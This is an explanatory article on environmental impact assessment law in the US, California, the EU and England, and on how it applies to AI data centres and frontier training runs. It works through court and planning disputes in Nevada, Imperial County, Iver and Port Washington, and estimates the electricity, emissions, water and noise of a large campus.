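# Impact assessments for data centres and frontier AI training runs: what they could achieve and how they cause delay

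## What an impact assessment is, and the two things it might cover

An impact assessment is a study of a project's likely effects, the alternatives to it and ways to reduce its harm. It must be complete before a public authority decides whether the project may go ahead. The US Congress started the practice with the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 (NEPA), which applies to decisions by federal agencies. In August 1970 California passed its own version, the California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA), which applies to approvals by state and local bodies. It was the first of numerous state laws descended from NEPA, according to *CEQA's Substantive Mandate Clouded by Appellate Court* (2011). European countries have worked under a common directive since 1985. Dams, motorways, refineries and power stations go through the procedure.

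Impact assessments might also cover two newer things, large data centres and frontier training runs. A data centre is a building full of computers, which in this case train and run AI models, and a frontier training run is the computation that produces one of the most capable models. Assessing either could in principle protect the neighbours' air, water and electricity supply, or improve safety by making a developer work out what a model might do before it exists, but it could also cause delay without doing either.

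### The steps in order

Impact assessments follow much the same sequence of steps under different laws, and a proposed ski resort illustrates it well. In 1978 Methow Recreation applied to the US Forest Service for a permit to build the resort on Sandy Butte, a mountain in a national forest in Washington State. The dispute over the permit reached the US Supreme Court, and Justice John Paul Stevens reviewed the file in detail in his opinion for a unanimous court, *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989).

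Screening comes first and decides whether a project needs an assessment at all. Rebuilding.tech's *Redesigning NEPA Regulation to Unleash American Energy* argues for shrinking the law, but fairly describes the three filters used under NEPA. The first is whether there is a "major federal action", a decision over which a federal agency has substantial control. The second is whether the action falls under a categorical exclusion, a class of actions that an agency has found normally harmless. If it doesn't, the third is whether it has a reasonably foreseeable significant effect. If it does, a full environmental impact statement (EIS) is required. If it doesn't, or nobody knows, the agency writes a shorter environmental assessment (EA), which ends either in a finding of no significant impact or in a decision to write an EIS. According to the paper, 95 to 99 per cent of EAs end in a finding of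 no significant impact.

The Sandy Butte resort needed a full statement. The next step was scoping, which means deciding which effects and alternatives the study must cover. Under the *National Environmental Policy Act of 1969*, as the U.S. Congress had amended it by July 2025, an agency must invite public comment on alternatives and impacts when it announces a full statement. In Europe, the developer can ask the authority for an opinion on the scope, and a member state may make that opinion compulsory. For Sandy Butte, the Forest Service chose a broad scope that included water, soil, wildlife and air on the mountain, as well as the houses, cars and wood stoves that a resort would bring to the valley below.

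The study compares its predictions with a baseline, which describes the place as it is and as it would become without the project. The state's Department of Game estimated that more than 30,000 mule deer lived in the area most at risk. The baseline for air quality was more complicated because the valley was growing anyway. The Forest Service found that even without the resort, extra traffic and wood smoke would push air quality below state standards unless somebody acted.

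The study covered 75 species and predicted that 31 would decline within a decade, 24 would increase and two would disappear from the area. The experts disagreed sharply about the deer. The Forest Service thought the herd might shrink by 15 per cent, while the Department of Game thought the loss could exceed 50 per cent. The final study reported both views without resolving the disagreement, which is quite normal. NEPA requires an agency to do new research only if the research is essential to choosing between alternatives and its cost and duration are reasonable.

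The Forest Service compared five alternatives, from no development to a 16-lift area for 10,500 skiers at a time. It also listed mitigation, meaning measures that reduce harm. It could order some of these itself, such as routing lifts away from wildlife and closing roads in the fawning season, but others, such as zoning and limits on fireplaces, were up to the county. Mitigation binds a developer only if the authority writes it into the approval. The Forest Service had circulated a draft for public comment in 1982, and the game department submitted its alarming figure for the deer in response.

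In July 1984 the Regional Forester approved a permit for the second-largest option, with room for 8,200 skiers. A decision can be followed by monitoring, which checks whether the effects turn out as predicted, and by judicial review, in which a court examines whether the authority decided lawfully. Four organisations sought judicial review of the permit decision.

The European text in the table below is the European Union's *Directive 2011/92/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014).

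| Step | NEPA (federal) | CEQA (California) | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | Exclusions first, then EA or EIS | Discretionary state and local approvals; ministerial ones (officials must grant them if fixed rules are met) escape | Listed heavy projects always; a second list by national threshold or case by case, normally within 90 days |
| Scoping | Public notice invites comments | Notice to other agencies | Authority's opinion, on request or by national rule |
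| Baseline and prediction | Reasonably foreseeable effects | Significant effects on the environment | Significant direct and indirect effects on people, nature, climate and heritage |
| Alternatives | A reasonable, feasible range, with "no action" | Feasible ones that would lessen the harm | Reasonable ones that the developer studied |
| Mitigation | Discussion required | Adoption required where feasible | Description required; the developer must carry out what the consent contains |
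| Public comment | On the notice and the draft | On the draft report | At least 30 days on the report |
| Decision | Free, once the study is adequate | Harmful projects need special findings | Reasoned conclusion; authority takes results into account |
| Monitoring | No general duty in the statute | Programme for the measures adopted | Required for significant adverse effects |
| Court | Federal court | State court | Court or other independent body, open to qualifying environmental groups |

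The table does not show who writes the assessment. Under NEPA, a federal agency writes the study, or supervises the project's sponsor while the sponsor writes it, and is responsible for the contents either way. In Europe, the developer writes the report with competent experts, and the authority examines it.

The United Kingdom based its planning regulations on the European Union's *Directive 2011/92/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2011) while it was a member state, and the steps in both are the same. The two texts have been able to diverge since the UK left. The British government's published copy of the directive includes no amendments made after 31 December 2020.

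The drift may soon become visible, because the European timetable is under negotiation. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a regulation to speed up assessments. The member states settled their position on 30 September 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Simplification* (2026), and lengthened some of the Commission's time limits, according to Eunews' *EU Council makes progress on the environmental omnibus packages* (2026). On 25 November the European Parliament voted by 367 to 268 to cap screening at 45 days and the whole procedure at 300 days, excluding the time a developer needs to write its report, according to the Slovak news agency TASR's *EP prijal pozíciu k nariadeniu o urýchlení environmentálnych hodnotení*. Parliament also wants easier treatment for "strategic projects", and the German agency dpa-AFX's *EU-Parlament befürwortet Lockerung von Umweltvorgaben*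 (2026) gives data centres as its example. None of this is law yet. The European Environmental Bureau, which belongs to a coalition that opposes the plan, expects a provisional deal early in 2027, according to its *Weber's EPP continues its crusade against nature, with the far right's help* (2026).

### A duty to study and a duty to stay within a limit

The opponents of the ski resort won in the federal appeals court, which held that NEPA required the Forest Service to develop the necessary mitigation before granting the permit. The court also held that if the Forest Service could not get good information about the deer, it had to analyse the worst case. The Supreme Court reversed on both points.

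Stevens wrote that NEPA prescribes a process and leaves the result open. Once an agency has properly identified and evaluated the harm, it may decide that other things matter more. The Forest Service could lawfully have approved the resort even if that meant losing 15 per cent of the deer herd, or 50 per cent, or all of it, because NEPA prohibits only "uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action". An impact statement has to discuss mitigation in reasonable detail, since nobody can judge how serious a harm is without knowing how much it would cost to fix. But the agency need not adopt a mitigation plan. Much of the plan in this case depended on the county, and the court thought it incongruous to make a federal agency wait for local officials to decide. The Congressional Research Service (2026) likewise says that finishing a NEPA review does not automatically grant or deny anything.

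NEPA therefore imposes a procedural duty. The agency must study a project's effects and publish the findings, but it can then decide freely. A substantive duty sets a limit and bars approval of any project that would break it. Stevens pointed to the Endangered Species Act, which requires every federal agency to ensure its actions are not likely to jeopardise the continued existence of a protected species. A bad enough forecast can stop a project under that law, but not under NEPA.

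Stevens said the document serves two purposes. It puts the facts in front of the agency before anyone has committed money, and it gives the public and other authorities information they can use. He added that the procedure is "almost certain to affect the agency's substantive decision". That may be right, but he cited no evidence for it. One could check the claim by comparing what developers proposed with what authorities approved.

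California's law falls between the two. Under *Public Resources Code section 21081* (Public.Law's copy), an agency may not approve a project with significant environmental effects until it has made a finding about each of them. It can find that changes to the project avoid or mitigate the effect, or that another agency has made such changes or should make them. Failing that, it can find that the mitigation and alternatives in the report are infeasible, but it must then also find that the project's benefits outweigh the damage. The agency records this last judgement in a statement of overriding considerations, which the California Water Boards' *Responsible Agency Adopts a Statement of Overriding Considerations* describes as covering projects approved "despite" their environmental damage. A Californian agency facing the Sandy Butte forecast would have had to take the feasible steps to protect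 the deer, but could then have let the herd shrink, provided it gave its reasons. The EU directive is closer to NEPA on outcomes, since it sets no level of harm at which an authority must refuse a project.

For AI, whether the duty is procedural or substantive matters more than the name of the procedure. Suppose a developer concludes that its next model might help somebody build a weapon. Under a purely procedural duty, it would have to record that conclusion, and publish it if the rules required, but could then train the model. A substantive duty could stop the training run, but only if someone had first defined a limit and given an authority the power to refuse. Defining a limit is much harder for a model's capabilities than for noise at a site boundary.

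### The facility and the training run

Discussions of AI and impact assessment tend to switch between data centres and training runs without distinguishing them. A data centre is a building at one address that stands for decades. Engineers measure its size in megawatts, the rate at which it can draw electricity. A training run is a computation that lasts weeks or months. Its size is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the total number of arithmetic steps, wherever they happen. The developer may move a run to another site or split it between several. One data centre will host many runs over its life, along with much other work, such as answering users' questions with a finished model.

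Existing assessment law is about buildings, or at least about physical change. The EU directive defines a project as construction works, other installations or schemes, or an intervention in the natural surroundings, and a training run inside a finished building fits that definition badly. NEPA applies to decisions by federal agencies, so it would not cover a run that a company can start without a federal permit on computers it already has. The timing is also a poor fit, because NEPA gives an agency two years to complete a full environmental impact statement, with extensions if it needs them, and the run would be over long before then.

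The legal scholar Thomas Le Goff (2025) describes the resulting gap in Europe in *The unsuitability of existing regulations to reach sustainable AI*. Authorities assess each data centre separately and before construction, which he argues misses the continuing effects of existing buildings and the combined effect of many new ones. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document the computing resources used in development, but largely leaves out the energy the models use afterwards. His text is a short contribution to a conference panel and includes no measurements, but it shows clearly that reporting duties for sites and for models fall under separate rules.

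The split also limits what each kind of assessment could find. An assessment of the building can cover diesel generators, cooling water and the local grid, but it can hardly cover the dangers of a model that nobody has designed yet and that the owner may train elsewhere. An assessment of the training run can cover the model's dangers but can hardly cover the generators, water or grid.

### What counts as a delay tool

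Three questions apply to both data centres and frontier AI training runs. What purposes could an assessment serve? How does it delay a project, and for how long? How could a legislature write the rules so that the assessment informs the decision without becoming a way to stall it?

A delay tool is a procedure that affects a project only through the time it takes, without improving the decision. Delay that improves a decision does not fall under the term, however long or unwelcome it is. A US federal appeals court drew a similar distinction in the 1971 Calvert Cliffs case, which *Major Cases Interpreting the National Environmental Policy Act* summarises. The Atomic Energy Commission had declined to consider changes to certain nuclear plants until they were built. The court objected, holding that some delay is inherent in complying with NEPA and that it is better to have the delay while protection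 is still possible than when corrections may cost too much to make.

The definition does not depend on motive. An opponent may sue only to delay a project and still bring out a fact that changes the design, in which case the suit was not a delay tool. A sincere objection may also delay a project by two years without changing anything. One can therefore often classify a delay only afterwards, and sometimes not at all.

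Sandy Butte is a fair example of the problem. Six years passed between the company's application and the 1984 approval, but part of that wait had nothing to do with the study, because Congress was considering whether to make the mountain a wilderness area. Opponents then sued. The Forest Service issued the permit only in July 1986, about a month after the trial court upheld its decision, and the appeals court ruled against the study the following year. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling in May 1989, so the opponents lost on NEPA, and the five years of litigation look like little more than delay. It is much harder to find out whether the prospect of a lawsuit had made the Forest Service write the study more carefully.

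## Which data centres have to be assessed

In the United States, a data centre built on private land, with private money and without a federal permit does not need a study under NEPA. Most private data centres meet these conditions or come close. Whether they are assessed then depends on state law and on how local officials classify the approvals they give. In England, the question of whether a project needs an assessment comes up when the developer applies for planning permission, and the answer depends on a judgement about the project's likely effects.

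### What makes a data centre a federal matter

NEPA applies to a "major Federal action", which Congress defined in 2023 as an action that the agency determines to be "subject to substantial Federal control and responsibility". "Major" therefore refers to the government's role in a project, not the project's size. The law can cover a small data centre on federal land but not a campus that draws as much power as a city. The definition excludes projects with little or no federal funding, and those in which an agency has minor involvement but cannot control the outcome. It also excludes decisions in which officials have no discretion, the federal counterpart of California's ministerial approvals.

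The clearest case of a data centre that has to be assessed is one built on federal land. The developer usually needs a right-of-way, which is permission to occupy the site, from the Bureau of Land Management. The bureau is part of the Interior Department and manages about 245 million acres, mostly in the west. It can refuse the right-of-way, so it controls whether the project can go ahead on that site.

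Under the statute, federal financial help, including loans and loan guarantees, makes a project subject to assessment only if the agency controls how the recipient uses that help.

Permits trigger NEPA reviews less predictably. A developer who fills a wetland needs a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers, and granting an individual permit is a federal action. But the Corps has also issued general permits for common kinds of building work that destroy little wetland. It assessed those permits when it issued them, so a project that qualifies for one needs no NEPA study of its own. Air permits for diesel generators and gas turbines matter more to most neighbours, but they don't trigger NEPA, because state agencies issue most of them and Congress exempted all actions under the Clean Air Act in 1974. Even when a permit does lead to a review, the agency may study only the part of the site it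 controls, such as a wetland crossing.

This would be different if the government built the data centres itself. In November 2024 a congressional commission proposed a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence. The Foundation for American Innovation's *So You Want to Ignore an Environmental Law* (2025) concluded that such a programme would trigger NEPA and the other main environmental laws. The foundation is a think tank that wants faster permitting, and the post also lists the exemptions and waivers the government could use to avoid delay.

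### The order of July 2025

On 23 July 2025 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14318, "Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure", to speed up construction by "easing Federal regulatory burdens" (quoted in Law Street Media's *Reporters Probe Trump’s Plan for Data Centers on Public Lands*). The order favours data centres that need more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI work, and the power lines and other equipment that serve them.

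A president cannot amend a statute by executive order, so this order tries to change how agencies apply NEPA. It directs them to presume that federal financial help worth less than half of a project's cost does not amount to substantial federal control. For a $1 billion campus, the presumption would cover any grant under $500 million, though the facts of a particular grant could defeat it.

The order also directed agencies to list existing categorical exclusions that might help such projects, and to work on new ones with the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversees NEPA. An agency cannot rely on an exclusion if something unusual about the site makes a significant effect likely. Exclusions suit parts of a data-centre project better than the whole. The Department of Energy, for example, had since 2024 excluded many rebuilds of existing power lines and some battery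 storage. It would be much harder to justify a finding that an entire campus of several hundred megawatts normally has no significant effect.

However, one part of the order could bring more data centres under NEPA. It directed agencies to make federal land available for data centres, and every project there needs a federal approval that NEPA covers. By October 2026 developers had proposed at least 17 campuses on the bureau's land in six western states, according to a count by the conservation group Center for Western Priorities, reported in CNA's *At least 17 data center campuses proposed on US public lands*. Building on this land in effect replaces local zoning with federal review. Much of it is remote and has neither electricity nor water, but Law Street Media reports that some developers want it because it lets them avoid the opposition they meet in towns.

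The Interior Department made the review lighter in February 2026, when it overhauled its NEPA procedures and gave applicants more scope to write the environmental documents themselves, according to Beatty Wozniak's *Federal Government Stays First Data Center Project on Federal Lands* (2026), a note by a law firm that serves the energy industry. Congress may go further. Solis's *Citing data center, tribal sovereignty fears, Nevadans push back* reports that the Senate voted in November 2026 to advance a bill that would let land managers use a less demanding analysis for more projects on public land. The bill's opponents expect those projects to include data centres and gas plants.

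Eleven months after the order, the Bureau of Land Management approved its first data centre by reusing an old study. The approval lasted less than four months.

### A solar farm's study for a data centre in Nevada

Townsite Solar 2, a company owned by the Houston hedge fund manager Skylar Capital Management, wanted to build a 167-megawatt data centre with 70 megawatts of battery storage at Boulder City, a small town near Las Vegas. According to the Los Angeles Times' *AI data centers are coming for federal land* (2026), the company first sought a site on city land, then withdrew that plan after residents campaigned against it in the summer of 2026 and turned to adjacent federal land. However, the company told the Las Vegas television station KTNV that it had submitted plans for both sites in January 2025, when both already had approval for solar power, as *First data center proposed on US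 public land sparks a small-town fight* reports.

The bureau's Las Vegas field office approved the federal site on 26 June 2026, according to a letter from the local congresswoman to Nevada's governor (Titus, 2026). The approval covered 88.5 acres. The bureau had written an EA for a solar plant on the site in 2023. For the data centre, it issued a "determination of NEPA adequacy" instead of a new EA. Officials use this form to check whether earlier studies already cover a new proposal. They concluded that the data centre was "essentially like" the solar plant and would have "similar anticipated impacts".

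Reusing a study is reasonable when the second project is like the first in the effects that matter, because repeating the work would take time and add no information. Here, the differences were easy to find. Boulder City appealed to the Interior Board of Land Appeals, a panel of administrative judges in the same department as the bureau. Two conservation groups, the Sierra Club and the Center for Biological Diversity, also appealed together. On 1 September Judge David Gunter stayed the approval, which stopped construction while the appeal went on. He noted that a solar plant supplies the grid, while a data centre draws from it (The Nevada Independent, *Judge orders pause on Boulder City data center*, 2026). The batteries had also doubled in size. The bureau had described both projects as taking "12 to 18 months" to build, when the solar plant would take 12 and the data centre 18. Beatty Wozniak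 explains that, in the board's view, this wording masked a 50 per cent increase in construction impacts. The increase mattered because the project's plans allowed for up to half a million gallons of water a day during construction.

The board found that the challengers were likely to win, though a stay does not settle an appeal. It also weighed the harm on each side, and held that Townsite's losses were real but temporary while the damage to the site would be permanent. Gunter accepted that data centres matter to the national economy, but he was not persuaded that this one did, or that a pause in Boulder City would be a "major setback" for American AI.

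The Bureau of Land Management's *Approved Decision of Townsite Data Center* presents the approval as support for faster permitting and as consistent with the July 2025 order. The company has said that it would supply its own power, use no drinking water for cooling and impose "zero direct or indirect costs" on the city. After the stay, it also promised a comprehensive environmental review. If the company's claims are right, an EA of the data centre could have shown it. According to Beatty Wozniak, the company's voluntary commitments helped its case but could not replace an analysis.

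Later in September the bureau asked the board to set the approval aside so that it could review the project again. Townsite did not object, but Boulder City did. According to the city's statement in KTNV's *Bureau of Land Management asks court to revisit Boulder City data center* (2026), the request would lift the stay without committing the bureau to a new EA or any public involvement. In mid-October the board affirmed that the bureau must carry out a separate review before the project can proceed, according to News From The States' *Data center project proposed on federal land gets sent back* (2026). That decision ended the approval, and in December 2026 the bureau was still reconsidering.

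An anonymous bureau employee told KTNV that the new scrutiny was "lip service" and that approval was a foregone conclusion. This is only one person's opinion, but NEPA would allow the bureau to approve the project after a proper study.

### Approval in pieces in Imperial County

On private land in California, CEQA applies instead. It doesn't require a review for ministerial permits, which officials must grant if a project meets set rules, so developers have a reason to design projects that need no other kind. Sebastian Rucci did this openly in Imperial County, a farming area on the Mexican border. His company, Imperial Valley Computer Manufacturing, planned a 950,000-square-foot data centre that followed the local zoning rules, and he argued that the county therefore had no discretion that would trigger a review.

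The building would be one of the largest data centres in California. Bot Mutiny's *Imperial County Judge Halts Proposed AI Data Center, Orders Full Environmental Review* (2026), a blog post that draws on court reporting, puts it at 330 megawatts. Its chips and cooling systems could use more electricity than the whole county did in 2024, according to KPBS's *Judge preparing to halt massive Imperial County data center, order environmental review*. Rucci told KPBS it would need 750,000 gallons of water a day. He said the water would be reclaimed, but the reporter could not verify this.

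The county accepted Rucci's argument and dealt with the permits separately. *Imperial County judge hears arguments over a data center lawsuit* (Dodd, 2026) reports that the county issued a notice exempting the grading permit, which covers earth-moving, and that the challengers said it did so before the planning commission could finish its report. In the spring of 2026 the county's Board of Supervisors approved a lot merger, which joins neighbouring parcels into one. A lot merger does not itself involve moving earth or burning gas, but this one allowed the data centre to go ahead.

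The city of Imperial, which has houses next to the site, and the Sierra Club both sued the county. Judge Brooks Anderholt ruled for them on 9 September 2026, holding that the county had abused its discretion by approving the merger before completing "the CEQA review required for the whole project". In his tentative ruling, he had written that the grading, the merger, a road closure, the electrical equipment and the water system all served the single purpose of building and running the data centre.

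Bot Mutiny, citing Courthouse News, quotes his reasoning: "Before classifying individual permits, the agency must identify the CEQA project." The order matters because an official who starts with the permits will find that each is small and governed by fixed rules, and will never consider what the finished campus would do. The whole project includes a large battery installation, a bank of gas generators and a new substation beside a residential neighbourhood, and Anderholt said the county should have analysed the hazards of those elements. He did not find that the harm would occur, and he did not need to, because the purpose of a review is to determine whether it would.

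The county had changed course before it lost. In June the supervisors had adopted an emergency moratorium on data centres until mid-2027, and Rucci sued over that as well. In August a second judge, Jeffrey Jones, indicated that he would strike down the moratorium because the county had not identified a "current and immediate threat" to health, safety or welfare, according to KPBS's *Judge poised to strike down Imperial County's data center moratorium* (2026). The two judges did not necessarily disagree about the risks, because they were applying different tests. Evidence that a project could have significant effects is enough to require a study, but an emergency ban needs much stronger justification.

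Rucci objected to the delay, writing after the ruling that "each year we are delayed will cost the area." A county study put the project's economic output at about $2.95 billion over 30 years, and a county analysis estimated about $12 million a year in new tax revenue. These estimates of the project's benefits are useful, but they have no bearing on whether a lot merger is ministerial. KPBS's *Court overturns approval of Imperial County data center, orders environmental review* reports that the county's lawyers never opposed the tentative ruling and that the county did not comment on the final one.

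The ruling sends the county back to the start of the approval process. In September Rucci said he would ask for a new trial and appeal if he did not get one. He also said the company had found other possible sites, further from homes. By then the state legislature had sent the governor a bill, SB 887, that would require a review of every proposed data centre in California.

### Promises at Iver

England's planning regulations follow the two lists in the European directive rather than distinguishing between ministerial and discretionary approvals. Neither list names data centres, so authorities usually classify them under the second list's entries for industrial estates or urban development. A project above the size threshold for those entries needs an assessment only if the screening decision finds that it is likely to have significant effects.

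Greystoke, a developer, applied to build a 90-megawatt data centre at Woodlands Park in Iver, a village west of London. The site is previously developed land inside the Green Belt, the ring of countryside where planning policy restricts building. Buckinghamshire Council refused the scheme twice. The government then took over the decision, and Angela Rayner, the minister responsible, approved the scheme in July 2025.

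Greystoke's application had no environmental impact assessment. According to Gowling WLG, a law firm that advises developers, it followed the precedent of larger data centres nearby, which is probably the best defence of Greystoke's approach. The government's screening decision instead counted measures that would reduce the harm, and concluded that with those measures in place the effects would not be significant. But the permission did not oblige Greystoke to carry them out.

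Officials screened the data centre on the assumption that it would include the measures, and found that it needed no study. They then gave permission that allowed it to be built without those measures, a version nobody had screened. Foxglove, a non-profit that campaigns on technology, and the environmental charity Global Action Plan brought a legal challenge in August 2025. On 19 January 2026 the government wrote to both groups, admitting a "serious logical error" and accepting that a court should quash the permission, according to *Government admits to “serious error” as permission granted for legal case* (2026) by their solicitors, Leigh Day.

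Lawyers on the two sides read the letter differently. Leigh Day took it as an admission that the project's impacts needed a proper assessment before the decision. Gowling WLG called it "a procedural capitulation, not a policy U‑turn", and advised developers that they can still count mitigation at the screening stage if they define it clearly and secure it by a planning condition or legal agreement. It also expected the court to quash the permission and the minister then to refuse the scheme, which would set Greystoke back at least two years.

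Greystoke fought on alone for three months after the government gave up. The dispute seems to have ended in April 2026, when Greystoke accepted that a contract with the council would have to make its environmental measures binding, according to Global Action Plan's *Landmark data centre case sets precedent for binding environmental protections* (2026). The charity's announcement does not make clear whether the 2025 permission formally survived, but it describes residents as still facing a data centre they do not want. It mentions no new assessment, and the campaigners went on asking the government to require one for every data centre.

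The challengers did not get the study they had sued for, but they got enforceable measures, including commitments on renewable energy, where before there had been only statements of intent. Because the lawsuit changed what the developer must do, it does not meet the definition of a delay tool. The outcome also suggests that, for a project of this kind, a contract may sometimes help the neighbours more than a study would.

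### A full study dropped at Port Washington

The largest of the four projects is the $15 billion campus that Vantage Data Centers is building with Oracle and OpenAI at Port Washington, Wisconsin, on Lake Michigan. It covers 672 acres, and its first phase alone needs 1.3 gigawatts, about fourteen times as much power as the Iver scheme. The land is private, but Wisconsin's own Environmental Policy Act applies to decisions by state bodies, and the project needed permits from the state's Department of Natural Resources.

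The department at first planned a full EIS but dropped the plan after the developers raised the concern that such a review would "kill the project". Emails that the Sierra Club obtained through public records requests show the reversal (Farah, 2026, *Lawsuit*). The department wrote a shorter analysis instead and issued the permits. In July 2026 the Sierra Club asked a county court to overturn the approval, arguing that the state had failed to examine the effects on wetlands, water supply, air quality and energy demand.

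The department declined to comment because of the lawsuit, so the public account of the episode comes almost entirely from the department's opponents. An agency may legitimately change its view of a project after hearing from the developer, who may know things about the site that officials do not. If the department had a technical reason for accepting a shorter study, its lawyers can give it in court. The phrase in the emails is still awkward for the department, because the cost of a review to the developer is not evidence of the project's effects on a wetland.

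The developers' fear that an EIS could end the project may well have been reasonable. An EIS cannot forbid anything, so it could have ended the project only through what it revealed or how long it took. Delay is the more likely worry for companies racing to bring computing power into use, and it does harm them. State law allows either a longer or a shorter study, and the developers had every incentive to ask for the shorter one. But when a developer warns that a study would end a project, officials cannot easily tell whether it objects to the delay or to what the study might find.

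Construction was already under way when the Sierra Club filed its suit. That makes any later victory less useful, because by the time a court orders an EIS for a half-finished campus, the main decisions about the site will have been made.

### Where the shortcuts went wrong

In the three disputes that reached a ruling or a concession, officials had asked a question they could answer from the documents on file instead of asking about the whole project's effects. In Imperial County they asked whether a lot merger follows fixed rules. In Nevada they asked whether a study of the site already existed, and at Iver whether the developer had proposed measures to reduce the harm. The answer to each question was yes, but that did little to settle what the project's effects would be. In Port Washington, according to the Sierra Club, officials did ask about the whole project's effects but then withdrew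 the question.

None of the rulings went against a data centre on its merits. "Process defeated this permit, not project design," Beatty Wozniak told its clients about the Nevada case, and the same is true of Imperial County. The missing step in both places was more than a technicality, because it would have produced the facts about power, water and noise. Without it, the judges had no finding on the merits to review. The shortcuts were also a bad choice for the developers. Nearly all federal EAs end in a finding of no significant impact, so an honest EA of the Townsite data centre had a fair chance of ending in approval, and that approval would have been much harder to overturn.

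These cases are weak evidence of how common such shortcuts are. Each had an opponent with the money and the will to go to court. The opponents were a city government, a national conservation group, and a pair of charities with specialist solicitors. A lot merger in a county where nobody objects doesn't reach a judge or a newspaper. The cases also leave out the larger number of projects that lawfully avoid review because they stand on private land in states such as Texas that have no general equivalent of NEPA.

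If the duty to assess depends on who owns the land or which permit a project needs, it also affects where developers choose to build. Some of the effects are good, as when Rucci looks for land further from people's houses. Townsite's move to federal land was less successful. The company no longer needed Boulder City's consent, but the project came under NEPA. The bureau approved it without consulting the city, which appealed and won.

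## What a data-centre assessment examines, and what it changes

Once an authority decides that a data centre needs an assessment, somebody has to predict the data centre's effects, and most of those predictions start from how much electricity it will draw. Nearly all of that electricity becomes heat, and the cooling system that removes the heat accounts for most of the water use and much of the noise. An error in the electricity figure will therefore make much of the study wrong.

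### Electricity and emissions

Data centres used about 4.4 per cent of US electricity in 2023, according to figures compiled in *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid, 2026). The paper cites forecasts of 6.7 to 12 per cent for 2028 and 9 to 17 per cent for 2030. Most existing sites draw less than 100 megawatts, but new requests to connect to the grid are generally for more than that, and some approach a gigawatt.

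Suppose a campus can draw 1 gigawatt and runs at 80 per cent of that on average. In a year it uses 0.8 gigawatts × 8,760 hours = 7,008 gigawatt-hours, or about 7 terawatt-hours (TWh). *The fallacy of sustainable Generative AI* (Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2026) cites an estimate that the world's data centres will use 945 TWh a year by 2030, more than Japan uses. About 135 campuses like this one would use that much.

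An assessor converts electricity use into emissions by multiplying it by an emission factor, the mass of a pollutant released per unit of energy. Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid give 111 kg of carbon dioxide per gigajoule of electricity for an efficient gas plant and 259 kg for a coal plant. Seven TWh is about 25.2 million gigajoules. The table applies their factors to two power mixes, first counting only carbon dioxide and then adding the methane that leaks from gas systems and coal mines.

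| Power mix | Carbon dioxide only | With methane, over 100 years | With methane, over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All gas | 2.8 | 3.5 | 4.7 |
| Half gas, half coal | 4.7 | 5.1 | 5.7 |

*Million tonnes of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent, for each year of operation.*

The methane columns are calculated on the basis that a tonne of methane warms the planet about 80 times as much as a tonne of carbon dioxide over 20 years, or 30 times as much over a century. They also use Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid's assumption that 2.3 per cent of the gas leaks. In their results, methane adds less than 1 per cent to the warming from gas power, but they seem to have entered 2.3 per cent as 0.023 in a formula that needs 2.3. With 2.3 entered instead, methane adds about two thirds over 20 years, so an assessment that ignores leaks can make a gas-powered campus look much cleaner than it is.

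The choice of power mix matters just as much. Suppose a region gets half its electricity from gas and half from carbon-free sources. The region's average emissions factor would give the campus 1.4 million tonnes a year. But if the carbon-free plants are already running at full output, gas plants will meet all of the new demand and the true figure is 2.8 million. Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid recommend using marginal factors, which count the emissions of the plants that respond to extra demand. A developer has an obvious reason to prefer the average factor, since it gives the lower figure here.

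### Air, water, noise and land near the site

To assess local air pollution, engineers first estimate what each machine on the site will emit. They then enter these estimates, along with wind and other weather data, into a dispersion model, which calculates how much pollution would reach the nearest homes. The authority compares the result with air quality standards.

Backup generators are a large part of this because most burn diesel. Using Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid's emission factors, a diesel engine without pollution controls emits about 45 times as much nitrogen oxides per unit of electricity as gas does. These gases irritate the lungs and help to form smog. Running the example campus on diesel for ten hours would release about 120 tonnes of them, compared with roughly 2,300 tonnes from running it on gas for a whole year. The gas figure is rough because the factor comes from small boilers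 without pollution controls. The diesel figure depends almost entirely on how many hours the generators run, and nobody knows in advance how often the grid will fail.

Many developers now plan to generate all their power themselves, usually from gas, which moves the pollution from a distant power station to the data centre's neighbourhood. Developers of 59 US data centres plan to build 90 gigawatts of their own generation, about half of it in Texas, according to figures from the research firm Cleanview in Jagran's *नई गवर्नर के सख्त नियमों से पहले SpaceX का बड़ा कदम*.

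Estimates of a site's water use usually start with water usage effectiveness, the litres it consumes for each kilowatt-hour its computers use. Onitiu and colleagues cite a European average of 0.58, and an average power usage effectiveness of 1.36, which means that a site uses 1.36 units of electricity for every unit that reaches the computers. On those averages, the computers in the example campus would use about 5.2 TWh a year, and the site would consume about 3 billion litres of water a year, or 2.2 million US gallons a day. Sebastian Rucci's figure for his Imperial County project, scaled up to a gigawatt, is about the same. But an average is a poor guide to any one site, because a campus that cools with air or recirculates its water may need far less. Neither figure includes the water that power stations use to supply the campus.

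Noise comes mainly from cooling fans, which run all the time, and from generators during tests. An acoustic model adds up the sources and allows for distance and barriers. Measurements in communities near data centres range from 40 to 59 decibels, according to Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid, who also cite a US outdoor guideline of 55 decibels. The guideline is a day-night average, which adds 10 decibels to noise at night. A constant hum of 50 decibels therefore counts as about 56, slightly over the guideline, but the same hum would be under the guideline if it stopped at night. Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid note that the evidence on health effects near data centres is limited and comes largely from measurements at particular sites.

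Effects on land are the easiest to predict, because assessors can compare the developer's site plans with maps of wetlands, farmland and wildlife habitat. During construction, rain also washes debris and chemicals off bare ground. In July 2026, state inspectors found that Elon Musk's AI company xAI, now owned by SpaceX, had started building on about 30 acres in Southaven, Mississippi, without the permits that control this runoff. One site had no controls around its storm drains, according to La Nación's *SpaceXAI started Southaven data center construction without water permits, Mississippi alleges*.

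### What assessments handle badly

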